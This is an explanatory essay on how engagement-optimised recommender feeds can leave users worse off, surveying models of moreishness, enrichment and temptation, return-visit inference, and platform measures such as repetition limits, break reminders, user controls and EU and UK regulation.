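People may not return to what is good for them, but a company assumes they do when it keeps whichever version of its feed brings them back most often. The news feed's reader could spend an hour on angry columns every evening and wish each time that she had stopped after ten minutes. Under another definition of harm, a feed harms her if it engages her but leaves her worse off by her own considered judgement. This definition requires some way of finding out what she thinks on reflection, but not a list of harmful items or a baseline for how her tastes should develop.

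### Why longer sessions can leave users worse off

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare social media to a bowl of potato chips at a party. A guest who has eaten nearly all of them may want more, or may be hoping the host will move the bowl out of reach. A host who goes by what guests eat will refill it either way. Their model leaves out profit because a platform that only wants to make its users happy can make the same mistake.

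The model divides the user's decision-making into an impulsive "system 1" and a reflective "system 2", and treats the reflective preferences as her real ones. After each item, she continues to the next on impulse with probability p, which Kleinberg and colleagues call the content's moreishness. Otherwise, she uses system 2 to decide whether to stay. Each item is worth v to her on average while she is still interested, and after each one she remains interested with probability q. For each item, she also gives up W, the value of what she could have done with the time instead.

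On average, she sees 1/(1 − q) items that she wants, and impulse then keeps her there for another p/(1 − p) that are worth nothing to her. This gives

session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

welfare = (v − W)/(1 − q) − W × p/(1 − p)

She foresees all this and stays away from the platform if her welfare from a visit would be negative. The table uses invented numbers, with v = 3 and W = 1.

| Feed | q | p | Items she wants | Items she doesn't | Session length | Welfare per visit |
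|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.8 | 0.8 | 5 | 4 | 9 | 6 |
| More interesting | 0.9 | 0.8 | 10 | 4 | 14 | 16 |
| More moreish | 0.8 | 0.9 | 5 | 9 | 14 | 1 |
| Even more moreish | 0.8 | 0.92 | 5 | 11.5 | 16.5 if she visited | −1.5, so she stays away |

The average session grows from 9 items to 14 whether the platform makes the feed more interesting or more moreish, but the user's welfare rises to 16 in the first case and falls to 1 in the second. The platform could not distinguish the two changes even with a full record of session lengths, because swapping p and q leaves the distribution of lengths unchanged.

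In the last row, sessions get longer as the feed becomes more moreish, and then the user suddenly quits, which would also puzzle the platform. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if the platform can vary only moreishness, sessions are longest at exactly the point where the user's welfare falls to zero, which in this example is a p of about 0.91.

Moreish content can be good for her, since people often enjoy what grips them. Suppose v rises with moreishness, from 3 when p is 0 to 3.8 as p approaches 1, and q stays at 0.8. Her welfare rises from 10 to 11 as p goes from 0 to 0.5, then falls to zero at about 0.93, where engagement peaks. Some moreishness helps her only if it adds enough value, which here means that v must rise by more than 0.2 over the full range. The paper's proposition omits this condition, but the proof includes it.

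Because the user in this model foresees her own weakness, she never visits if doing so would leave her worse off on average than she would be without the platform. The platform can therefore harm her only by giving her less than a better feed would. Real users may be less perceptive. Someone who believed that p was 0.8 when it was really 0.92 would keep visiting and lose 1.5 each time. Kleinberg and colleagues cite experiments in which people induced to give up social media seemed no less happy, and in some cases happier, which is hard to explain if everyone visits only when it benefits them.

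### Separating enrichment from temptation

Showing people only what is good for them does not work either, because they may not choose it. *Recommendation and Temptation* (Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck, 2025) gives an example from one co-author, who ordered *Lawrence of Arabia* as a first DVD from Netflix and returned it unwatched four months later. The co-author finally watched it on a 15-hour flight, with little else to do.

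In this model, every item has enrichment, which is its real value to the user, and temptation, which is its immediate appeal. The user picks the option with the highest choice score, a weighted average of the two. The options are the recommended items plus one outside alternative, such as another app or going to bed. If she later rates what she consumed, her rating is based on a second weighted average, which gives more weight to enrichment because people reflect more when they rate than when they choose.

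With both scores and their weights, a platform can work out how enriching an item is. Suppose that enrichment has a weight of 0.25 in the reader's choices and 0.75 in her ratings, which are typical values in the paper's simulations. Then

enrichment = 1.5 × rating score − 0.5 × choice score

The formula marks an item down if she chooses it more eagerly than she rates it.

The recommender should then show the item with the highest expected enrichment, counting what she gets from the outside alternative if she turns the item down:

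chance she picks it × its enrichment + chance she doesn't × average enrichment outside

In this invented example, outside alternatives have an average enrichment of 3, and their choice scores follow a normal distribution with a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2.

| Item | Enrichment | Temptation | Choice score | Rating score | Chance she picks it | Expected enrichment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
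| Guide to hospital waiting times | 8 | 0 | 2 | 6 | 7% | 3.3 |
| Lively video on hospital funding | 6 | 5 | 5.25 | 5.75 | 55% | 4.6 |
| Angry column | 2 | 8 | 6.5 | 3.5 | 77% | 2.2 |

A recommender that ranked by clicks would show the column, and one that ranked by ratings would show the guide, which she would almost always ignore. The video is the best choice, although it comes second on both scores. If she were revising for an exam and her alternatives had an average enrichment of 7, the rule would choose the guide instead, mainly because it would rarely distract her.

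Anwar and colleagues prove that a platform with full knowledge of these quantities does best by applying this rule in each round without planning ahead. In their model, consuming an item removes it from the catalogue but doesn't change the user's tastes. Choosing the best item for the moment can fail badly in Chee and colleagues' model, where each choice does change the user's tastes.

Real platforms would have to estimate these quantities from choices and ratings. To do so, a platform must know the difference in weights and when a user has rejected everything it offered. It must also assume a shape for the distribution of the choice scores of outside alternatives, learn the average enrichment of those alternatives, perhaps through a survey, and assume that their enrichment is unrelated to their choice scores. The last assumption is implausible because enrichment is part of the choice score.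 With a weight of 0.25 on enrichment, it can hold only if each extra unit of enrichment comes with, on average, a third of a unit less temptation.

Errors in the weights can also reverse a recommendation's apparent effect. If the platform assumed that ratings reflected enrichment alone, it would value the angry column at 3.5 and conclude that the column was better for the reader than her alternatives, when it is worse.

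In simulations with 1,000 users and 250 items, the rule produced more enrichment than ranking by clicks, ratings, temptation or enrichment alone, even when the platform had to estimate everything from data. When the alternatives were more tempting and less enriching than the platform's own items, ranking by clicks did better than ranking by ratings because it kept users away from those alternatives. The simulated recommender showed 15 items at a time. By the paper's reasoning, 14 of these could only distract users from the best one, so the results may understate what the rule can achieve.

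A second test used film ratings from MovieLens, and the rule again did better than the other methods. The data contain no clicks, so Anwar and colleagues simulated them from when people rated films. They also assumed that ratings reflected enrichment alone, fitted their model, and treated the fitted model as true. The test therefore shows that the rule works if the model is right, but gives little evidence that the model is right. It also scores each method by enrichment, so it doesn't show how many clicks a platform would lose.

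A recommender could also make no recommendation when one is unlikely to help. Uğurel and Yabe (2026), in *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior*, propose two tests for suggestions about where to go, where a bad suggestion wastes a trip. The probability that the outing is worth the travel must be high enough, and the user's expected regret must be low. They describe regret as a comparison with what the user would have picked on her own, but their formula compares the suggestion with the best option available. Someone who usually chooses badly might therefore get no suggestion even when one would have improved on her own choice. Similarly, a news feed that showed nothing would not help a reader who then searched for fabricated stories.

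### Inferring welfare from return visits

Most people never give ratings. *System-2 Recommenders* (Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues, 2024), a paper from Meta's AI research lab, tries to infer welfare from when users come back. It proposes that a visit spent on moreish content may tempt a user back within hours, but that this effect soon fades, while the effect of a useful visit lasts longer.

They model visits with a Hawkes process, in which each event temporarily raises the rate of further events, much as an earthquake sets off aftershocks. A user has a base rate of visits, and at a time d after any earlier visit, that visit adds

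m · f · e^(−fd) + w · s · e^(−sd)

to the rate. Here m is the number of extra visits that its moreishness will prompt on average, and w is the number that its utility will prompt. The first effect fades at the rate f and the second at a slower rate, s.

The next table uses the paper's usual rates, f = 4 and s = 1, with time in days. The visit spent on angry columns has m = 0.4 and w = 0.1, and the visit spent on useful guides has m = 0.1 and w = 0.4.

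| Time since the visit | Extra visits per day after angry columns | Extra visits per day after useful guides |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.70 | 0.80 |
| One day | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Two days | 0.01 | 0.05 |

Each visit prompts, on average, half an extra visit in total. A company that only counted return visits would rate the two equally, and would have to look at when the return visits happened to tell the two apart.

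Each user has two profiles, one for moreishness and one for utility, and each item has a profile that can be matched against both. The recommender estimates the user's two profiles from the record of visits, then ranks items by the inner product of the item's profile and the user's utility profile, leaving out moreishness.

Agarwal and colleagues prove that enough data would reveal both profiles, provided that the two effects fade at different rates and the content of the visits varies enough to cover every dimension of the item profiles. What the user sees must also not depend on when she visited before. Any feed that adapts to her recent visits would break this condition. The proof mistakenly uses the same variable for the date of a visit and the time since it, but the result still follows from a simpler argument. How each visit's effect fades reveals its m and w, and comparing visits with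 different content then reveals the profiles.

The mathematics can only separate a fast effect from a slow one. Agarwal and colleagues assume that the slow one is utility, and they support this with evidence that people's long-term use of a platform correlates with how much they benefit from it. They acknowledge that they do not model long-term addiction, so someone who has opened an app every morning for years out of habit would look like a satisfied user. If the news feed had given its reader a lasting appetite for stories of official wrongdoing, her return visits would count as evidence that the stories were good for her.

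The method has also only worked on artificial data, which the researchers generated from their own model for one user at a time. One test used 1,024 samples of 1,000 visits each. A person who opened an app 20 times a day would need 140 years to make that many visits. A platform could pool data from similar users, as the paper suggests, but it would have to know which users were similar before estimating their profiles.

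The estimated profiles were very inaccurate when the two effects faded at the same rate, and became accurate as the rates moved apart. Ranking by estimated utility reached the highest possible score. Ranking by engagement, which the paper models as the sum of moreishness and utility, scored only about half that once the two profiles conflicted slightly. The drop was so sharp partly because each item in the catalogue closely matched just one of ten unrelated directions. Few items could therefore be both moreish and useful, so a recommender that switched to moreish items lost almost all of its match with utility.

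### The burden of training the algorithm

Users could instead try to teach an engagement-driven recommender what they want by engaging with nothing else. Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, calculates how much foresight this takes. In one example, a person wants calm music while working but is also a fan of a singer whose songs are distracting. She decides deliberately whether to start a song, but decides on impulse how long to let the service keep playing similar ones. The singer's songs keep her listening longer, so the service favors them.

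Suppose that calm music is worth 10 to her each time and the singer 8. If she refuses the singer, she loses 8 now but gets 10 instead of 8 from then on, so she needs four more recommendations to make up the loss. In general, refusing pays only if the number of recommendations she takes into account, counting the current one, is more than

value of calm music / (value of calm music − value of the singer)

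which here is 10/2, or 5. If she is less patient, she does better by her own lights to accept the singer every time, and the algorithm ends up training her. The threshold rises to 10 if the singer is worth 9, and falls to 2 if the singer is worth 5. People therefore need the most patience to correct a feed that is only slightly worse than the one they want, although they also lose least by leaving it alone.

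These thresholds apply when most other users like the singer, so the service offers the singer by default. If enough people share this user's wish for calm music and would refuse anything else, the service offers calm music from the start and nobody has to make a sacrifice.

Shirali also shows that a signal requiring slight effort, such as an extra click to show disinterest, makes the task easier, because the listener can tell the algorithm what she wants while still sometimes enjoying the singer. If the singer keeps her listening twice as long as calm music does and the effort of clicking is set at 0.1, the threshold falls from 5 to about 3. If the singer keeps her listening ten times as long, it falls only to about 4.7. The signal helps less when the singer is more tempting, because she has to accept the singer less often to discourage the algorithm. In the second case, she has to accept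 the singer less than one time in ten.

The result is purely theoretical and assumes that users know what each item is worth to them and that the algorithm has learned how they behave. A real user who refuses a song often cannot tell whether her refusal affected the next recommendation. That uncertainty would probably make her less willing to try to influence what she is shown, so the true burden may be heavier than in the model.

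### Evidence from real feeds

None of these papers tested its proposal on a live platform, but studies of simpler feeds give some idea of what happens when a recommender relies less on engagement. Anwar and colleagues cite a study by Smitha Milli and others that compared Twitter's engagement-based recommendations with tweets chosen by stated preference. Users felt fewer negative emotions and more satisfaction with the political tweets chosen by stated preference. The engagement-based recommendations contained more antisocial content.

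These are reactions to individual tweets, which may not reflect whether users' lives improve overall. In the later experiment on X by Gauthier and colleagues, switching users from a feed of followed accounts to the algorithmic feed raised engagement but had no detectable effect on wellbeing.

A feed of followed accounts, the example Anwar and colleagues use, is also a crude way to rank by stated preference. A reader may follow a columnist for her reporting on hospitals but not want to see her arguments with other columnists. Asking users about each post would be more precise, but a platform can ask about only a tiny fraction of posts. In an approach that Anwar and colleagues attribute to Milli, Belli and Hardt (2021), a platform uses a rarer but more informative action, such as pressing a button to see less of something, to infer what more common actions indicate about value to the user.

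Facebook's model for demoting posts that users considered bad for the world came closer to ranking by survey. But people can read a post that is bad for the world without regretting it. Facebook weakened its model because of lost visits, and a platform that asked users about their own experience instead could lose more visits or fewer. In the model of Kleinberg and colleagues, making the feed less moreish always shortens the sessions of people who already visit, but it can also bring back people who had quit.

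### When the recommender has shaped the judgement

All these proposals treat a user's considered judgement as the standard, and their underlying models assume this judgement doesn't change while she uses the platform.

| Model | What can change | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Kleinberg and colleagues | Whether she has had enough for this visit | The average value and moreishness of the content |
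| Anwar and colleagues | Which items and alternatives are available | The enrichment and temptation of each item |
| Agarwal and colleagues | How likely she is to come back | Her utility and moreishness profiles |
| Shirali | The algorithm's estimate of what she wants | Her interests during a session |

Agarwal and colleagues name this as a limitation. Shirali allows what a person wants to change between sessions, but not because of what the algorithm showed them. By contrast, Chee and colleagues' model lets tastes change but has no measure of welfare.

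If recommendations change what people value on reflection as well as what they click on, surveys have the same problem as clicks, because both measure preferences that the recommendations have shifted. The news feed's reader at first valued the guide and the angry column equally, but valued the column three times as much after her tastes had shifted. Suppose these values represent her considered views, not just her impulses. A platform that surveyed her at the start would have no reason to favour the column, but one that switched from clicks to surveys after the shift would show her the column and could accurately report that she preferred it.

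The experiment on X is direct evidence that this can happen to at least one kind of stated preference, because the algorithm changed whom people chose to follow. A feed based only on those choices would still have reflected the algorithm's influence after the algorithm was removed.

A recommender that uses survey answers instead of clicks still has an incentive to make users easier to satisfy. Acting on that incentive might even do more damage than maximising clicks, because changes in people's considered views may last longer than changes in their impulses.

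How much this matters depends on how far feeds can change people's considered judgements. In experiments by Liu and colleagues and by Gauthier and colleagues, recommendations changed political attitudes only slightly, if at all, over up to seven weeks. If judgements about what is worth watching are equally stable, a survey mostly measures judgements that the feed did not create. But opinions on policy may be harder to change than a taste for a certain kind of video, and many people have used the same platforms for years.

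A platform could test this by randomly assigning users to one of two feeds for several months, then asking both groups to rate the same items. Any difference in the ratings would show how much to discount later surveys. The test could show that a feed had changed users' judgement, but not whether they should accept the change, which depends on their meta-preferences.

Treating the reflective self as the real one is also a problem, even if no recommender has influenced it. People may overrate what they think they ought to enjoy, and so buy a copy of *Lawrence of Arabia* and never watch it. Anwar and colleagues argue that users who could choose in advance would always pick the paper's system over an engagement-based one. That is true in their model, but only because the reflective self makes the choice and the system serves that self. Someone who is tired at the end of the day and wants to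 watch something silly may legitimately object to the feed she chose that morning.

Considered judgement also depends on what people believe. A reader who believes a fabricated story about a hospital cover-up may value it more than anything else she has read that month and feel no regret afterwards. By her own judgement, the story has made her better off, so a feed that ranked by survey answers would still need a separate filter to keep it out. The ranking also would not penalise safe items that made her want to find the story.

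## Limits on repetition, diversity, breaks and user controls on deployed platforms

To rank by welfare, a platform has to estimate what people value. Platforms also use cruder measures that need no such estimate, such as spacing out similar posts, mixing in other topics, prompting people to take breaks and letting them correct the feed. These measures are easier to deploy, but the recommender keeps learning while they are in place. In one large experiment, it apparently learned to keep people watching for longer.

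### Limits on repetition

Repetition limits address harm that builds up from permitted items. YouTube introduced them for teenagers in autumn 2023, for videos that, according to its *Building content recommendations to meet the unique needs of teens and pre-teens*, may be fine individually but could become a problem for some younger viewers if repeated. The limits originally covered videos that compare physical features and idealise some types, idealise certain fitness levels or body weights, or show social aggression such as intimidation. YouTube later added bad financial advice, delinquent or negative behaviour, and portrayals of teenagers as cruel. A committee of outside experts helped choose the categories. YouTube says it limits these videos because teenagers are more likely than adults to form negative beliefs about themselves after repeated messages about ideal standards.

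In December 2021, TikTok (2021) announced tests of a similar measure for videos about extreme dieting or fitness, sadness and breakups. The announcement followed a *Wall Street Journal* investigation that used a bot designed to act like a depressed user. After 36 minutes, 93% of the videos TikTok showed the bot were about sadness or depression, according to Tom's Guide's *TikTok just made a huge change to its For You feed*. Two TikTok executives, Grover and Wang, later described limits on themes of sadness, extreme exercise or dieting, and sexually suggestive content.

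Amnesty International's *Dragged Into the Rabbit Hole* (2025) reports that TikTok still drew test accounts set up as French teenagers into depressive content after they signalled an interest in sadness or mental health struggles. The test measured exposure rather than harm, and it did not compare the feed with one without limits, which might have been worse. But if the limits were meant to prevent such runs of videos, they failed for these accounts.

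YouTube's description of its limits gives no threshold and no results, and the threshold matters a great deal. If a teenager's feed shows 400 videos a day, a rule against showing two dieting videos in a row would still allow 200 dieting videos a day. A limit of one in 20 would allow 20 a day, or 600 a month, about as many as in the earlier example of a teenager who worries about her weight.

Spacing the videos out also differs from showing fewer of them. If the harm comes from a low mood that deepens over ten sad videos in a row, spacing could prevent it. But under attraction, a user's long-run average tastes depend on the share of each kind of item she consumes, not the order, so spreading the same dieting videos evenly across the month would leave her with much the same tastes as watching them in bursts.

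The limits do less to address harmful items that people find for themselves. They would help only if the restricted categories happened to include the safe items that resemble the harmful ones. Neither company's list includes accurate, angry columns about officials, and adding them would be hard to justify.

Platforms may lose little engagement by limiting repetition for the most exposed users. In the Facebook experiment by Kalimeris and colleagues, people who had been seeing a lot of mildly sexual videos interacted slightly more with the platform when it showed them fewer. That result may not extend to sad videos or videos about diets, which people might watch more compulsively.

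### Rules for variety

Diversity rules apply to the whole feed instead of a list of sensitive topics. TikTok describes a check that replaces some top-ranked videos if they are too similar, for example because they use the same sound. The company also avoids showing two videos in a row by the same creator, and adds some recommendations from outside a person's expressed preferences. A rule based on creators and sounds would still allow ten dieting videos if each had a different creator and sound.

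A designer can enforce variety with a penalty, which lowers an item's score if it resembles one already picked, or with a quota, which reserves places for other kinds of items. The difference becomes important once users' tastes have shifted.

In the news feed example, the guide to hospital waiting times and the angry column both start with a score of 7.4. Suppose the feed has two places and there is a second column with the same profile as the first. A repetition penalty of 5 then gives the guide the second place. After the reader's tastes have moved halfway towards the columns, each column scores 20.1 and the guide 2.7. The second column now takes the second place despite the penalty, so the penalty no longer keeps the feed varied once her tastes have narrowed.

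A quota would still show her the guide. At first this wouldn't reduce clicks, because she is equally likely to click the guide or a column. After the shift, the feed would have a click-through rate of 73% with two columns and 60% with one column and the guide. The platform therefore has the strongest reason to drop the quota for the users whose tastes have narrowed most.

Adding variety can also increase harm. Users may reject the added items and look elsewhere, as in the illustration with items A and B, or their preferences may shift further away from those items through biased assimilation. A diversity rule is most likely to help if the added items are different enough to change the mix but appealing enough that users choose them.

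### Suggested breaks

A break limits exposure to everything in the feed. By default, YouTube shows users under 18 a reminder to take a break after every 60 minutes of watching and a bedtime reminder at 10 p.m. Both reminders now fill the screen. YouTube's announcement gives no figures for how many teenagers stop watching when they see one.

Breaks need not reduce engagement in the long run. Saig and Rosenfeld's *Learning to Suggest Breaks* (2022) treats a user's interest as a limited resource that a platform can exhaust, and proposes an algorithm that learns when to suggest breaks so as to maximise long-term engagement. The algorithm is based on Lotka–Volterra models, which ecologists use to describe how populations of predators and prey affect each other.

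A simpler model from fisheries illustrates the idea. Let I be the user's interest, between 0 and 1, and e how intensively the feed draws on it. Interest grows back at the rate I(1 − I) and the feed uses it up at the rate eI, so it settles where the two are equal, at I = 1 − e. Engagement is then

eI = e(1 − e)

A feed with an intensity of 0.8 leaves interest at 0.2 and gets engagement of 0.16. If breaks reduce the intensity to 0.5, interest recovers to 0.5 and engagement rises to 0.25. The platform gains from the lower intensity, much as a fishing fleet catches more in the long run if it leaves enough fish to breed.

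Saig and Rosenfeld assume that long-term engagement is closely tied to wellbeing, and acknowledge that more work is needed to establish how well their model fits reality. The connection is doubtful, since in the model of Kleinberg and colleagues, sessions can be longest when users gain nothing from visiting. A break that restores a reader's appetite for angry columns could benefit the platform while harming the reader. Breaks chosen for the reader's welfare might have to be longer or more frequent than those that maximise use.

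### A sleep reminder that kept people awake

A large Chinese short-video platform tried to persuade people to stop watching at night, but its attempt had the opposite effect. In *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) analyse the experiment, which ran from 29 April to 6 May 2022. Twenty-eight celebrities recorded videos, mostly under 30 seconds long, telling viewers that it was late and time to sleep. The platform randomly assigned 10% of its users to a treatment group. When these users opened the app between 1 and 5 a.m., the recommender raised the score of the reminder videos until one appeared in the feed.

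The researchers compared 100,000 treated users with 100,000 from the control group. About 18% of the treated users received a reminder, as did 2% of the control group, because the videos could also appear without the boost. During the campaign, night-time use was 14.75% higher in the treatment group than in the control group, and total use was 2.18% higher.

| Outcome | Campaign week | Week 1 after | Week 4 after | Week 8 after |
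|---|---|---|---|---|
| Night-time use | +13.8% | +6.9% | +5.0% | +3.6% |
| Total app use | +2.1% | +0.9% | +0.9% | No detectable effect |
| Live-stream viewing | No detectable effect | No detectable effect | No detectable effect | No detectable effect |

These figures average over everyone in the treatment group, most of whom never received a reminder. Luo and colleagues estimate that for users who received one only because of the boost, the increase equalled 93% of average night-time use. That average includes people who never open the app at night, so the 93% figure does not mean that these users nearly doubled their own night-time use.

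Luo and colleagues argue that the campaign retrained the recommender. In their model, updates are costly, so a platform updates its policy only if new data change its estimate of a preference by more than a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 10 percentage points, and a group of users would watch most if celebrity videos made up 60% of the feed, but the recommender estimates 20%. In the simplest version of the model, consumption is 1 minus the squared gap between these shares, or 0.84. If ordinary data move the estimate a tenth of the way to the truth, it reaches only 24%, so the policy stays the same. If the campaign's data move it halfway, to 40%, the recommender updates its policy, and consumption rises to 0.96 and stays there after the campaign ends.

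The feed changed in a way that fits this explanation. Over the following eight weeks, games' share of recommendations was 3.9% higher than in the control group, anime's was 2.5% higher, and books' was 2.4% lower. These are relative differences, so games made up about 4.1% of recommendations instead of 3.9%. The categories that gained most tended to be those that had previously appeared alongside celebrity content in users' feeds. In almost every category, people also became more likely to watch what the feed recommended. Luo and colleagues take this as a sign that the recommender was matching individual videos to users better.

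The researchers did not observe the algorithm's updates, so other explanations remain possible. If people watch more games and less news at night, a lasting habit of staying up later could shift the shares without any change in the recommender's estimates of their preferences. The share of celebrity entertainment rose by only 0.6% after the campaign, which is surprisingly little if the campaign had mainly revealed an undetected taste for celebrities. Luo and colleagues also expected the largest change among users who had previously seen a moderate amount of celebrity content. The estimates follow that pattern, but the differences between groups are not statistically significant.

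The evidence that use rose is much stronger than the evidence for why it rose. Assignment was random, and the campaign had no detectable effect on treated users who stayed off the app at night. The true effect may be larger than the estimate, because data from treated users also influence the recommendations shown to the control group. The reminders may have worked as intended for some people. Among those who had not used the app at night in the week before the campaign, night-time use was about 2% lower in the treatment group, a difference of borderline statistical significance.

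The experiment shows that a measure meant to reduce use can increase it for weeks. Because the experiment tracked use but not sleep or wellbeing, it does not show how much harm the extra viewing did. If retraining caused the increase, other safety measures that change what people see could have similar effects. For example, a diversity rule might reveal a user's taste for a topic that the recommender would not otherwise have recommended.

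A platform could try to prevent this by excluding responses to safety campaigns from its training data. It would also need to decide how to treat the videos people watched next, which the campaign may have influenced too. YouTube's full-screen reminders may carry less risk, because they don't compete for a place in the feed and responses to them reveal less about a viewer's tastes. Luo and colleagues leave the effects of such interface changes to future research.

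### Controls for users

User controls let people act on their meta-preferences. A reader who clicks on angry columns but wishes she didn't can tell the platform to show her fewer. None of the measures above can distinguish her from a reader who clicks on the same columns and is happy to do so.

In practice, user feedback may not have a lasting effect on a feed. Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *When 'For You' Isn't for You*, tested how TikTok's feed responds to user signals. Marking a video "Not Interested" was the most effective explicit signal, but the option was hard to find. Once accounts stopped signalling that they weren't interested in a topic, that topic came to dominate many of their feeds again. In Shirali's model, a signal that requires a little effort makes it easier to train an algorithm, but if the signal's effect wears off, the user has to keep making the effort.

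TikTok also lets users reset their feed. Social Media Today suggests that the company loses little by offering this because its recommender will quickly relearn their interests. A reset erases the platform's estimate of a user's tastes but doesn't change the tastes themselves. If the news feed's reader reset it after her tastes had shifted, and it then showed her one guide and one column, 88% of her clicks would go to the column, and the recommender would soon return to its earlier estimate of her tastes.

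A reset is more useful to someone whose tastes have already changed for other reasons, or who resets the feed after some time away. Under attraction, a user's tastes drift back towards her inherent ones while she is away, so the recommender would start learning from tastes closer to those. To make a reset last, a platform could combine it with a variety quota over the following weeks.

### When users cut back by themselves

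Users can also protect themselves by consuming less. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh (2025), in *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users*, work out when this is worthwhile. A user's opinion x lies between −1 and 1, and her innate opinion is x₀. If she clicks on a recommendation with the stance u, then with the paper's usual settings her next opinion is

0.25x₀ + 0.2x + 0.55u

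If a user does not click, her next opinion is about 0.56x₀ + 0.44x, where x₀ is her innate opinion and x is her current one, so she moves back towards her innate opinion. If she starts firmly against a policy, at −1, and always clicks while the platform keeps recommending content in favour of it, at 1, her opinion settles at 0.375, which is moderately in favour.

Her score depends on how much she consumes and how far her opinion ends up from where it started:

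w × share of recommendations clicked − (1 − w) × final distance from x₀

The weight w, between 0 and 1, reflects how much the user cares about consuming content relative to keeping her opinion. The next table compares three ways of using the platform, with w = 0.5. The adaptive user divides her time into blocks of eight recommendations and clicks only on the first few in each. Whenever a block ends with her opinion at least 0.1 from its starting point, she clicks on three fewer in the next block.

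| Behaviour | Long-run share clicked | Opinion at the end of a block | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always click | 100% | 0.375 | −0.19 |
| Taper off and quit | 0% | −1 | 0 |
| Adapt to drift | 25% | −0.99 | 0.12 |

The adaptive user does best. She ends up clicking two recommendations in every eight, and her opinion has time to recover during the other six. If she cared more about content (a higher w), always clicking would score better, and it beats quitting once w exceeds about 0.58. Adapting helps only if her tolerance for drift is low enough. Someone who would accept a drift of 1.5 never cuts back, and so gets the same score as someone who always clicks.

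The adaptive user's score overstates how well she does because it counts her opinion only at the end of a block. After her second click, her opinion reaches 0.32, then takes several steps to return. If the score used her average distance from x₀ throughout the block, it would be about −0.09, and she would do better to quit. This temporary drift matters for harm because she may search elsewhere while her opinion is furthest from where it started.

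Quitting protects a user less if her friends keep using the platform. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems*, the later paper by the same researchers, adds social influence, assuming that the user's friends affect her opinion but she does not affect theirs. Suppose her friends also start at −1, always click and settle at 0.375. With the same settings, but with her friends' opinions replacing her own previous opinion, her opinion settles at about −0.39 even after she stops clicking altogether.

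In that model, she never increases her clicking again after cutting back. With a tolerance of 0.1, her friends alone would keep her beyond it, so she would continue to cut back even though clicking less could not bring her within it. Quitting also has a smaller benefit, and is now better than always clicking only if w is below about 0.43.

In both models, a user knows her innate opinion and notices when she has moved away from it. A real user who has come to believe the stories she reads may not regard the change as drift. When users cut back, the platform loses more engagement than it would from most measures it might adopt itself, so it has some reason to prevent drift if enough users react this way. But if few users notice the drift, the platform loses little by ignoring it.

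### Whether the law covers harm from acceptable items

Platforms' duties under the European Union's Digital Services Act extend beyond illegal content. Services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess and reduce systemic risks from how they design and run their systems, including recommenders. These risks include serious negative effects on people's physical and mental wellbeing. Platforms that children can use must also take appropriate and proportionate measures to keep them safe.

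A regulator can object to a feed even if every post in it is lawful and acceptable. The European Commission took the preliminary view in February 2026 that TikTok's addictive design breached the Digital Services Act, citing features such as infinite scroll, autoplay and highly personalised recommendations. TikTok can contest this view before the Commission makes a final decision. Amnesty International also argues that TikTok breaches the Act by failing to make its platform safe for children.

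This approach suits harm that builds up on the platform. The Act concerns risks arising from the service, so the approach could in principle also cover harmful items that users find elsewhere. But a regulator would need evidence that the feed had made people look for those items, and existing studies don't provide it. A change in tastes that left someone's wellbeing intact would be even harder to cover under the Act, unless the regulator could show that it interfered with a fundamental right.

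The Act also requires the largest platforms to offer a version of each recommender that does not rely on profiling. People can use this version to avoid further personalisation, but it may do little to undo past influence. The experiment on X suggests that people keep following the accounts they found through the algorithm.

The UK's Online Safety Act 2023 addresses repetition more explicitly. Its duties to protect children cover some lawful content, and its definition of harm includes cumulative harm from encountering content repeatedly. However, the duties apply only to kinds of content that are harmful to children. These could include posts that promote extreme dieting, but almost certainly not accurate columns about officials' mistakes, even if a feed showed a teenager hundreds of them and this led her to look for made-up stories.
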